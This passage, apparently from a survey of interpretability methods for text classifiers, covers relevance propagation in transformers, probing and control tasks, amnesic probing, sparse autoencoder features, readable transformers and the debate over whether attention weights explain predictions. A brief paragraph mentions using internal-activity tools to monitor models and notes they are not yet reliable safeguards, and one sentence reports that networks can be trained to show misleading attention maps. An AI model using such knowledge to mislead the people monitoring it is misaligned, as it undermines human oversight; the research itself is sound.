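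In attention, the problem is that both factors of a product depend on the input. Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, so that it adds 2 to the logit. Gradient times input gives a score of 2 to the value and another 2 to the weight, which makes 4 in all. In a full attention head, the weights come from a softmax over matching scores $s$. If these scores and the token representations $x$ both average zero under the attention weights, the surplus for each output $y$ of the head is

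$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,x)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}$$

The covariance is zero only if the matching scores are unrelated to the tokens' content, which is unlikely because the head computes them from that content.

Layer normalisation causes a bigger error. It rescales the entries of a vector to a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}$$

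Layer normalization turns both (2, 4) and (20, 40) into approximately (−1, 1), so shrinking its input has almost no effect on its output. The sum of the gradient times input scores estimates the effect of shrinking the input, so the scores nearly cancel. The total score of the layer's inputs is only a fraction $\epsilon/(\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon)$ of the total score of its outputs, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This fraction is about a millionth if the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$.

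Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants during the backward pass. Each step is then a weighted sum, and the usual proportional rule applies. For attention it becomes

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j \frac{\alpha_{ji}\,x_i}{\sum_{k}\alpha_{jk}\,x_{k}}\,R(y_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is the share that token $i$ receives in the mixture for token $j$. Programmers only need to block the gradient at those two places and compute gradient times input as before, which takes no extra time.

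The gain was measured by replacing every token in a text with an unknown-word token, then restoring the real tokens one by one, starting with the highest score. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct label's probability as tokens are restored. A higher value means the method ranked the decisive tokens nearer the top.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion in tweets | Hate in tweets |
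|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .673 | .516 | .640 |
| Gradient times input | .847 | .920 | .652 | .772 |
| With constant attention weights | .855 | .911 | .675 | .797 |
| With constant divisor | .907 | .935 | .735 | .829 |
| With both | .908 | .939 | .750 | .838 |

Most of the gain comes from the divisor. Holding only the attention weights constant made the result slightly worse on IMDB.

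They also used the method to look for bias in a public sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But "lee", "barry" and "coen" were among the names that pushed reviews most strongly towards a positive label, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed them towards a negative one.

Holding the attention weights constant means they receive no relevance. If "not" acted only by drawing attention away from "good", it would score zero. The LSTM version of LRP has the same weakness, since it assigns no relevance to gates.

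Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead split the relevance of each product equally, so the weight of 0.5 and the value of 4 receive 1 each. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax to the matching scores:

$$R(s_i)=s_i\Big(R(\alpha_i)-\alpha_i\sum_k R(\alpha_k)\Big)$$

Achtibat and colleagues let a constant term absorb part of the relevance at the softmax, because a softmax over zeros still gives every token an equal weight. A positive matching score gains relevance if its attention weight holds more than a proportionate share of the total relevance. They then split the score's relevance equally between query and key. They handle layer normalisation as Ali and colleagues do.

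AttnLRP's rules were tested on IMDB reviews with LLaMa 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. The test removed tokens in order of increasing relevance, then of decreasing relevance, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50, the earlier rules 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23 and gradient times input 0.12.

AttnLRP has no such clear lead on BERT. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar removal test, in which AttnLRP scored 0.83 on short review sentences, compared with 0.79 for the earlier rules, and 6.36 on IMDB, compared with 6.75. The paper also compares both methods with occlusion, which it uses as the reference. On the short sentences, the earlier rules had a correlation of 0.52 with occlusion and AttnLRP only 0.22, while on IMDB both were at about 0.25. The paper attributes much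 of the gap to the softmax rule. But occlusion is a doubtful reference for long texts, because it gives redundant words a score of zero. It scored 3.14 in the IMDB removal test, about half the score of either set of LRP rules.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a programmer writes a calculation. For $2\times3\times4=24$, splitting the score equally at each multiplication gives the three factors 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. In a digit recogniser without a softmax, reordering the multiplications left every output unchanged, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.79. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also points out that early implementations of the 2022 method applied LRP rules only in the attention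 blocks, not in the feed-forward blocks. Published scores for that method may therefore come from different procedures.

### Probing classifiers

Relevance scores measure how much a word mattered, but not what the network represented about it. To study those representations, researchers use a probing classifier, or probe, a small model that predicts a property from another model's internal representations. For example, to test whether a network distinguishes "love" the noun from "love" the verb, a researcher runs it on sentences with known parts of speech, collects the representation $h$ of each word, and fits a probe such as $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$ without changing the network.

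A high score may only show that the probe is good at learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that it keeps in every sentence. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

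$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe trained to predict 45 parts of speech from ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM, was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not consistently improve selectivity.

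Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy is higher because it makes the word itself easier to identify, and many words have one usual part of speech.

Control tasks are an imperfect check on a probe, because accuracy on the random tags depends partly on the representation. The new kind of probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although it had ranked as the most selective in the paper's other tests. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or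 a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the representations, which penalises a complicated probe without a control task.

Researchers still use controls, often to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it when transplanted into a direct answer. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than their controls. On AUC, which ranges from 0 to 1, the average improvement was 0.284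 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Removing a property

Even a selective probe does not show that the classifier uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a representation has two entries, one for sentiment and one for tense, and the logit is 2 × sentiment + 0 × tense. A probe could read off the tense perfectly, but changing the tense entry would never change the label. Fine-tuned classifiers may well contain such unused information, since BERT learns a lot about grammar in pre-training that a sentiment task does not need.

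Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) proposed a direct test in *Amnesic Probing*: remove the property and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They fit a linear probe with weight vector $w$ and subtract from each representation the part that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Researchers then fit a new probe to the altered representations and repeat the removal until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common answer. In the example, removing tense this way would set its entry to zero and leave the logit unchanged, while removing sentiment would destroy the prediction.

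Removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what information those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Removing part-of-speech information made BERT much worse at predicting hidden words than the random removal did. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although a probe could decode that information well. Across properties, a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

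The test has two limits. The projection removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may still recover the property in another form. It also removes anything correlated with the property. If names occur mostly in favourable reviews, deleting the direction for names will also delete some information about sentiment, and researchers cannot tell from a drop in accuracy whether the classifier used the names or the sentiment.

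### Sparse autoencoder features

Probes and removal require the researcher to name a property in advance. Sparse autoencoders look for properties without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation $h$ as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. A common version computes

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat{h}=W_d a+b_d$$

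and trains the weights to minimise $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|a_j|$. The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ accurate, and the second keeps most of the activations $a_j$ at zero. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

A linear classifier can use these features in place of words, and the product $w_ja_j$ of a feature's weight and its activation is again its exact contribution to the logit. But unlike words, features have to be interpreted, and the name a researcher gives a feature may fit only some of the texts that activate it.

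Evidence is mixed on whether sparse autoencoder features make classifiers more accurate. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), Jack Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers built on these features outperformed both bag-of-words models and classifiers trained on the hidden representations, on tasks such as detecting toxic text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison across more than a hundred datasets. They tested conditions that ought to favour readable features, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

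*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to classify the sentiment of film-review phrases and sentences. A logistic regression on these features was 76.1% accurate, compared with 62.9% for a bag-of-words model. The bag-of-words model is a very weak baseline that seems to have used a list of sentiment words. An SVM on ordinary word and n-gram counts reached 77.4% on MR, a similar set of film-review sentences. The gap between the paper's two models therefore suggests that the features capture more than listed sentiment words, but it doesn't show that they beat word counts in general.

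The experiment mainly tested whether attribution scores matched the features' effects inside GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed selected 116 features that were active in at least 5% of the texts and had a nonzero weight in the logistic regression. They increased one feature at a time at the last token and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these effects, with and without regard to sign.

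| Score for each feature | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, logistic regression | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight in the logistic regression | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP tracked the size of the effects modestly and their direction not at all, while the regression weights did the reverse. Averaging probably explains much of SHAP's failure on direction. For a linear model, the average SHAP value of feature $j$ is

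$$\Phi_j=w_j(\bar{a}_j-\mu_j)$$

where $\bar{a}_j$ is the feature's mean activation in the 2,000 texts under study and $\mu_j$ its mean in 100 background texts. Both sets come from the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely a matter of chance. A feature with a positive weight can easily get a negative average. In single sentences, where this cancelling does not occur, SHAP did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.144 among active features compared with −0.311 for the averages.

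The SHAP values are exact for the logistic regression, but the test compares them with GPT-2's word predictions, and the two models may use a feature differently. The correlations are also fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis on ten random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

In the small neural network, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another fairly well (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but matched the effects poorly, so agreement between methods does not guarantee that their scores are accurate. Xie and Al-Moubayed then edited sentences so that they knew the cause of each change. When they added a clause with a sentiment word, SHAP separated the features that had changed from random others with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUC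 was 0.520, barely above chance. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the change was real, but it may have been spread thinly over many features.

Sparse autoencoders were part of an effort to explain the complete workings of large models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic says a full explanation is difficult to reach, and moves the team's effort to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. There has been more progress on tools that put a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

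### Transformers built to be readable

Another approach is to restrict the transformer during training so that its mechanism is readable afterwards. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, train transformers that convert exactly into Python code. Each token has a set of named variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. An attention head uses one variable to set what it looks for, a second to find matching tokens, and a third as the value to copy. It attends only to the nearest match and stores the result as a new variable, without overwriting the old ones. A head therefore becomes a short list of "if" statements, and a feed-forward layer becomes a lookup table.

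Such discrete choices have no gradients, so Friedman and colleagues train probabilities over the options and gradually concentrate them on one option per choice. After training, they keep only the most probable option for each choice. For text classification, each word starts with several variables, each with 64 possible values. The program averages the final variables over all tokens and applies a linear classifier, so the contribution of every variable of every token to the logit can be computed exactly.

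The programs were compared with ordinary transformers and with naive Bayes, a simple bag-of-words classifier, which used single words as its features. Both kinds of transformer started from ready-made word vectors but had no other pre-training. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Dataset | Bag-of-words | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (TREC) | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
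| Film reviews (MR) | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjectivity | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topics | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The programs lost little accuracy, but on three of the four datasets word counts scored within about two points of both transformers, so there was little advantage to preserve. Only question classification clearly required more than single words, and on that dataset the program kept most of the standard transformer's lead over word counts. Neither transformer came close to the 86.6% that a pre-trained BERT scored on MR.

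In one example, the program had to choose the type of answer for a question that began "how many people". The word "world" in the question favoured a place by itself, but an attention head copied a variable from an early position in the question, and the copied value favoured a number. The head's code shows exactly which position it copies from in each case. The copied value, 7, is harder to interpret because it covers "how", "when", "year", "time" and "date", which suit questions about numbers, but also "are", "for" and "there".

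Longer programs are harder to follow. A program that recognises balanced brackets had 9,975 lines, or 892 after automatic pruning. Training also fails on harder problems, even when a correct program exists. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the length and vocabulary of some artificial tasks from 8 to 16, the programs scored more than 50 points lower than standard transformers in the worst case. On a string-reversal task, training found a correct solution when the researchers set the attention choices by hand, which suggests that finding good attention patterns is the main obstacle.

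Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report published in August 2026 by the company Guide Labs, apply a looser restriction to a much larger model. Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and an ordinary transformer as its main part. Between the transformer and the output layer is a concept module, which expresses the final representation as a sum of directions for named concepts and a remainder. In simplified form, the logit of an output token $y$ is

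$$z_y=\sum_k c_k\,(v_k\cdot W_y)+u\cdot W_y$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $v_k$ its direction, $u$ the remainder and $W_y$ the output weights for that token. If a user prompts the model for a label, the label's logit divides exactly into contributions from concepts. Raising or lowering $c_k$ then changes the output without retraining.

The module needs training texts labelled with concepts. Madsen and colleagues built a system that reduced hundreds of millions of free-form tags to about 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens. The model also learns to fill in masked tokens, so it treats a mask as missing information. Attribution methods can therefore use the mask as a natural baseline, which BERT classifiers often lack after fine-tuning.

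Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Across a range of model sizes, the concept module reduced performance by a small, roughly constant amount. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and routed more of each prediction through them.

The explanation is exact only from the concepts onward. The equation shows how much a concept such as "injustice" adds to a label's logit, but not how the layers below computed the concept's strength, and those layers are as hard to trace as any other transformer's. The remainder $u$ contains no named concepts, so the explanation is less complete when more of the logit comes from $u$.

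## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention weights are the easiest numbers to read inside a classifier because the model already computes them and viewing tools can display them on the text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that they also form an explicit map from token to token, unlike the state of a recurrent network. Many researchers have therefore taken a large weight as a sign that a token mattered to the decision.

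The dispute over that reading began in 2019 with LSTMs. An LSTM with attention produces a hidden state $h_t$ for every token, gives each state a weight $\alpha_t$, and classifies the weighted average. In a two-label task, with output weights $\theta$, the logit is

$$z = b + \theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = b + \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)$$

The amount a position adds to the logit is therefore its attention weight multiplied by $\theta\cdot h_t$, so a position with a large weight adds nothing if $\theta\cdot h_t$ is zero.

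### The case against

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested the agreement by ranking the tokens of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by the change in output when they deleted the token. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between attention and the other two measures, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ranges cover the two labels of each task.

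| Dataset | Bidirectional LSTM, gradient | Bidirectional LSTM, deletion | Separate word vectors, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

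The last column comes from a network that transforms each word vector separately before the attention layer, so no vector contains information about another word. Agreement was much better for this network on every dataset. Jain and Wallace doubted that such simple networks need explaining, but the difference in agreement turned out to be important.

The low values in the LSTM columns are partly due to the choice of measure. Kendall's correlation counts every pair of tokens equally, so in a long review it mostly reflects the order of hundreds of tokens that have almost no weight. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) instead used Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the large values, in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*. For their own LSTMs, they found a correlation between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on the sports posts. But the choice of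 measure cannot explain the gap between the LSTM and the separate word vectors, because Jain and Wallace used Kendall's correlation for both.

Jain and Wallace then varied the weights of trained networks while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01, and for this review they found a set concentrated on "was". For many texts in every dataset, the search found weights that differed from the originals by almost as much as is mathematically possible. Notes on patients with diabetes were an exception. They usually contain a few decisive words, and moving the weight away from those words changed the prediction.

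In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that a weight indicates how much the attention layer's input at that position matters, regardless of which words shaped that input. Their networks sorted questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings. To remove a position, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and ran the final layer again.

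Some of the networks applied their last attention layer to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the label. Redundancy may explain much of this, since a post about sport can contain several sentences that each identify the topic.

Serrano and Smith ranked the positions in a text and removed them from the top down until the predicted label changed. With a good ranking, few removals should be enough. Ranking by attention weight usually did better than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight did better still. In each of the 16 networks that combined information from different words before the attention layer, the number of texts for which the gradient ranking took fewer removals was at least 1.6 times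 the number for which the attention ranking did.

The number of removals needed to change the label also depended on how widely the network mixed words. When a recurrent network had processed the whole text first, the label often changed only after a large share of the positions had been removed, even in texts of hundreds of words. It changed much sooner in convolutional networks, which mix each word only with its two nearest neighbours on either side. It changed even sooner in networks with no mixing, where attention weights ranked the positions about as well as gradients did, or better.

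### Objections and new tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that were trained jointly with all its others, so replacing the weights afterwards creates a combination that training never produced. The search for alternative weights also treats each text separately, so it has one output to preserve and many weights to adjust (179 in an average IMDB review).

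Different attention weights can give the same logit. For example, suppose a text has three words, and $\theta\cdot h_t$ is 1, 2 and 3 at their positions. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a logit of 2 (leaving out $b$), and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Such alternatives exist for almost any text, whether or not the original weights were informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding another does not make the original false.

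One proposal is to check first whether the network needs attention at all, by training a copy in which every position gets the same attention weight. Another test put the LSTM's attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
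|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word | uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | learned by this network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | transplanted from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

On the news and sports datasets, using uniform weights lowered the score by less than a point. Shuffling the weights could hardly have changed the results there, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets as test cases. On the other four, the simple network scored higher with the transplanted weights than with the weights it learned itself, although the differences on SST are small. They take this as evidence that the transplanted weights are not arbitrary.

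The transplant shows that an LSTM's weights help predict the label, but it does not establish that the LSTM relied on the words with large weights. An LSTM that has processed the whole text can pass on context through the weights, for instance by giving "good" less weight after "not". The simple network would then benefit from the word "not", even though the attention map would not show its influence.

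Wiegreffe and Pinter also compared networks trained from different random starting points. On SST, the attention weights hardly differed between networks. On hospital notes for patients without diabetes, they varied a great deal, which makes the extreme alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for such notes less surprising. A further experiment confirmed that developers can deliberately train a network to have misleading attention weights while keeping its predictions much the same.

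### How words mix across positions

Both critical papers found that attention works better as an explanation when earlier layers haven't mixed information between words. Each attention weight applies to a position, and after mixing, that position also contains information from other words. In "not good", for example, an LSTM's hidden state at "good" already reflects "not". If that position gets all the weight, an attention map will highlight only "good", although "not" may have decided the label.

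Mixing also explains why shuffling changes so little. If the hidden state were the same vector $h$ at every position, the weighted average would be $h$ whatever the weights. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how close LSTMs come to this by averaging the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all of them. On IMDB the result was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. Their LSTMs also gave 28.6% of the attention on Yelp reviews to punctuation marks, which were only 11% of the tokens, possibly because the state at a full stop summarises the text before it.

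Every layer of a transformer mixes information from different tokens, so an attention weight on "good" in the tenth layer is a weight on a mixture of "good" and other words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure how much each input token contributed to each representation in BERT. A token's contribution to its own representation fell with every layer, although it usually remained the largest, and most of the rest came from nearby words.

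In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) studied a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared the classification token's attention weights with the effect on the prediction of replacing each word with an unknown-word token. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

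Brunner and colleagues also proved that the weights of a transformer head are often not unique. In the three-word example, the weights had to preserve one number. A head in BERT-base outputs a combination of value vectors with $d=64$ entries, so alternative weights have to preserve 64 numbers and still sum to one. For a text of $n$ tokens, this leaves at least

$$n-d-1$$

independent directions in which the weights can change without any effect on the output. A text of 128 tokens has at least 63. Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect and examining the rest, which they call effective attention. It can include negative numbers, so it no longer divides attention into shares.

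Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because a head cannot produce every set of weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the proof covers only how a head combines the value vectors, not how it computes the weights from queries and keys. When that step is included, whether the weights are unique also depends heavily on the length of the key vectors.

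### Large weights on nearly empty vectors

A position can also have a large weight and contribute almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix. They measure a token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$. In an invented text of two tokens, the weights and the contributions can point in opposite directions:

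| Token | Weight | $f(x)$ | Length of $f(x)$ | Length after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| awful | 0.1 | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0.5 |

A map of the weights would make the full stop look nine times as important as "awful", but "awful" contributes more than five times as much to the head's output. The full stop's weight still has an effect, because it leaves only a tenth of the weight for "awful". With all the weight, "awful" would contribute ten times as much as it does now.

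*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Judging by gradients, changing those weights would barely affect the output. The paper suggests that this attention works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. The softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, so a head that attends from verbs to their objects has to put its weight somewhere even when the current token is not a verb. The separator is a convenient place because every input contains it.

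Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors are short. Across BERT's heads, the rank correlation between the weight on the separator and the length of its vector was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, which pass on less. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, while their weights hardly depended on frequency. A map based on weights alone therefore misses one way BERT reduces the influence of words like "the".

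In language models that generate text, attention weight concentrates on the first tokens instead. Abnar and Zuidema attribute this to the rule that tokens cannot attend to later ones. If four tokens each spread their attention evenly over everything they can see, the first receives 52% of the total and the last receives 6%, whatever the words are. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens "attention sinks" and gave the same reason as for the separator, that surplus weight must be assigned to some token, adding that nearly every position can see the first ones. They also found that models broke down when these tokens were dropped from memory during long texts. A model can therefore need a sink even if the sink's weight does not reflect the content of the text.

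Many studies leave special tokens out of their attention maps. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns that this is unjustified if attention to those tokens affects the output. Attention to special tokens does affect the output in the two-token example.

### Proposed repairs

**Attention rollout.** Abnar and Zuidema try to undo the mixing by following attention back to the input. They average the heads in each layer and add the residual connection, through which a token keeps its old representation. If $W_\ell$ is the averaged attention matrix of layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, then

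$$A_\ell=\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

and the classification token's row of $R$ gives a share to each input token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "good" gives "not" a weight of 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2, while "not" attends only to itself. The residual connection halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.1. After two layers, the share of "not" in "good" is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, more than twice the 0.2 that the second layer's raw weights show.

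On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the replacement scores from 0.29 to 0.71. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. It reached 0.70 but requires much more computation. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, however, the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13 with rollout and 0.14 with flow. The verb task may be unusually easy because one word should decide the answer.

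Rollout also ignores the lengths of the vectors, and it gives the same map for every label. *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to a generative model and tested how well it found the relevant words in question-answering passages. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention weights and observes the effect on the output. Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for encoders such as BERT, so this was a hard test.

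**Vector lengths.** Measuring vector lengths, as Goro Kobayashi and colleagues do, corrects the error in the two-token example, but a length has no sign and does not show how later layers use the vector. If the next layer multiplied the two entries of the vector for "awful" by 4 and 3 and added the results, the word would contribute nothing, because 4 × (−3) + 3 × 4 = 0. In 2021 Kobayashi and colleagues extended the analysis to residual connections and layer normalisation, and found that attention between tokens had less effect on BERT-like models' representations than researchers had assumed. Relevance propagation goes further and traces a particular label's logit through all of these parts.

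Mohankumar and colleagues changed the LSTM to make its hidden states more distinct. One version subtracts from each hidden state the part it shares with earlier ones, and another penalizes similar states during training. With the penalty, the similarity between hidden states on IMDB fell from 0.69 to 0.08. On Yelp, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79, and the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

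Accuracy fell by about a point on IMDB, to 88.5%, and by nearly two on SST, to 80.0%. A network that does not mix information between words scored almost the same, with 88.3% and 80.1%. On these datasets, the penalty may have made attention readable by removing most of what the LSTM gained from context. This did not happen on Yelp, where the LSTM with the penalty scored 95.4% and the network without mixing scored 92.9%.

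*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) studies tasks in which a single segment of the input determines the label. Ordinary training sometimes produced networks that were accurate but attended to the wrong segment. This was less common with training methods that push most attention weights towards zero.

A transformer has many attention matrices, so users have to choose how to combine them. In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) average the heads, multiply them or pick one, do the same for the layers, and read the resulting matrix in one of four ways. They try every combination, which gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 maps for BERT-base. For each text they keep the map with the best faithfulness score, which they compute by replacing each token in turn with the unknown-word token.

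On hate-speech posts, the chosen maps scored 0.528, compared with 0.487 for integrated gradients and 0.455 for a plain average of heads and layers. This comparison favours the chosen maps because they were selected using the same score. When Mylonas and colleagues compared the maps with words that people had marked, integrated gradients scored highest at 0.391, followed by the chosen maps at 0.369 and the plain average at 0.366.

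The selection also makes attention redundant. The faithfulness score is highest for a ranking that puts the tokens with the largest effects first and gives each effect the right sign. Occlusion scores provide this ranking and these signs, and the procedure already has to compute them to compare the maps. Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova raised the general form of this objection in 2020. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), they asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist.

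### The position since 2024

Most of the early arguments were based on experiments with particular networks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) instead derives formulas for the explanations of a simple attention-based classifier. It finds that attention weights and post-hoc methods give quite different explanations, and that post-hoc methods capture more of the useful information.

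Recent experiments on large language models also suggest that the attention a piece of text receives can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models that had been told not to use a certain word. The share of attention on "Do not" was 0.006 whether the models obeyed or failed, and the share on the forbidden word was 0.012 when they obeyed and 0.011 when they failed. The paper describes attention as a routing signal, which shows where a head reads from but not how the model uses that information. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted five kinds of passage into a model's context in a small experiment with 36 matched cases. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect ranked third in attention. Neither experiment involved a text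 classifier, but both are consistent with the results on LSTMs.

Researchers still use attention weights but make narrower claims about them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention connects the parts of an input, and does not equate it with how the hidden states evolve. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* treats the weights as a source of hypotheses, which researchers have to test by disabling the relevant heads.

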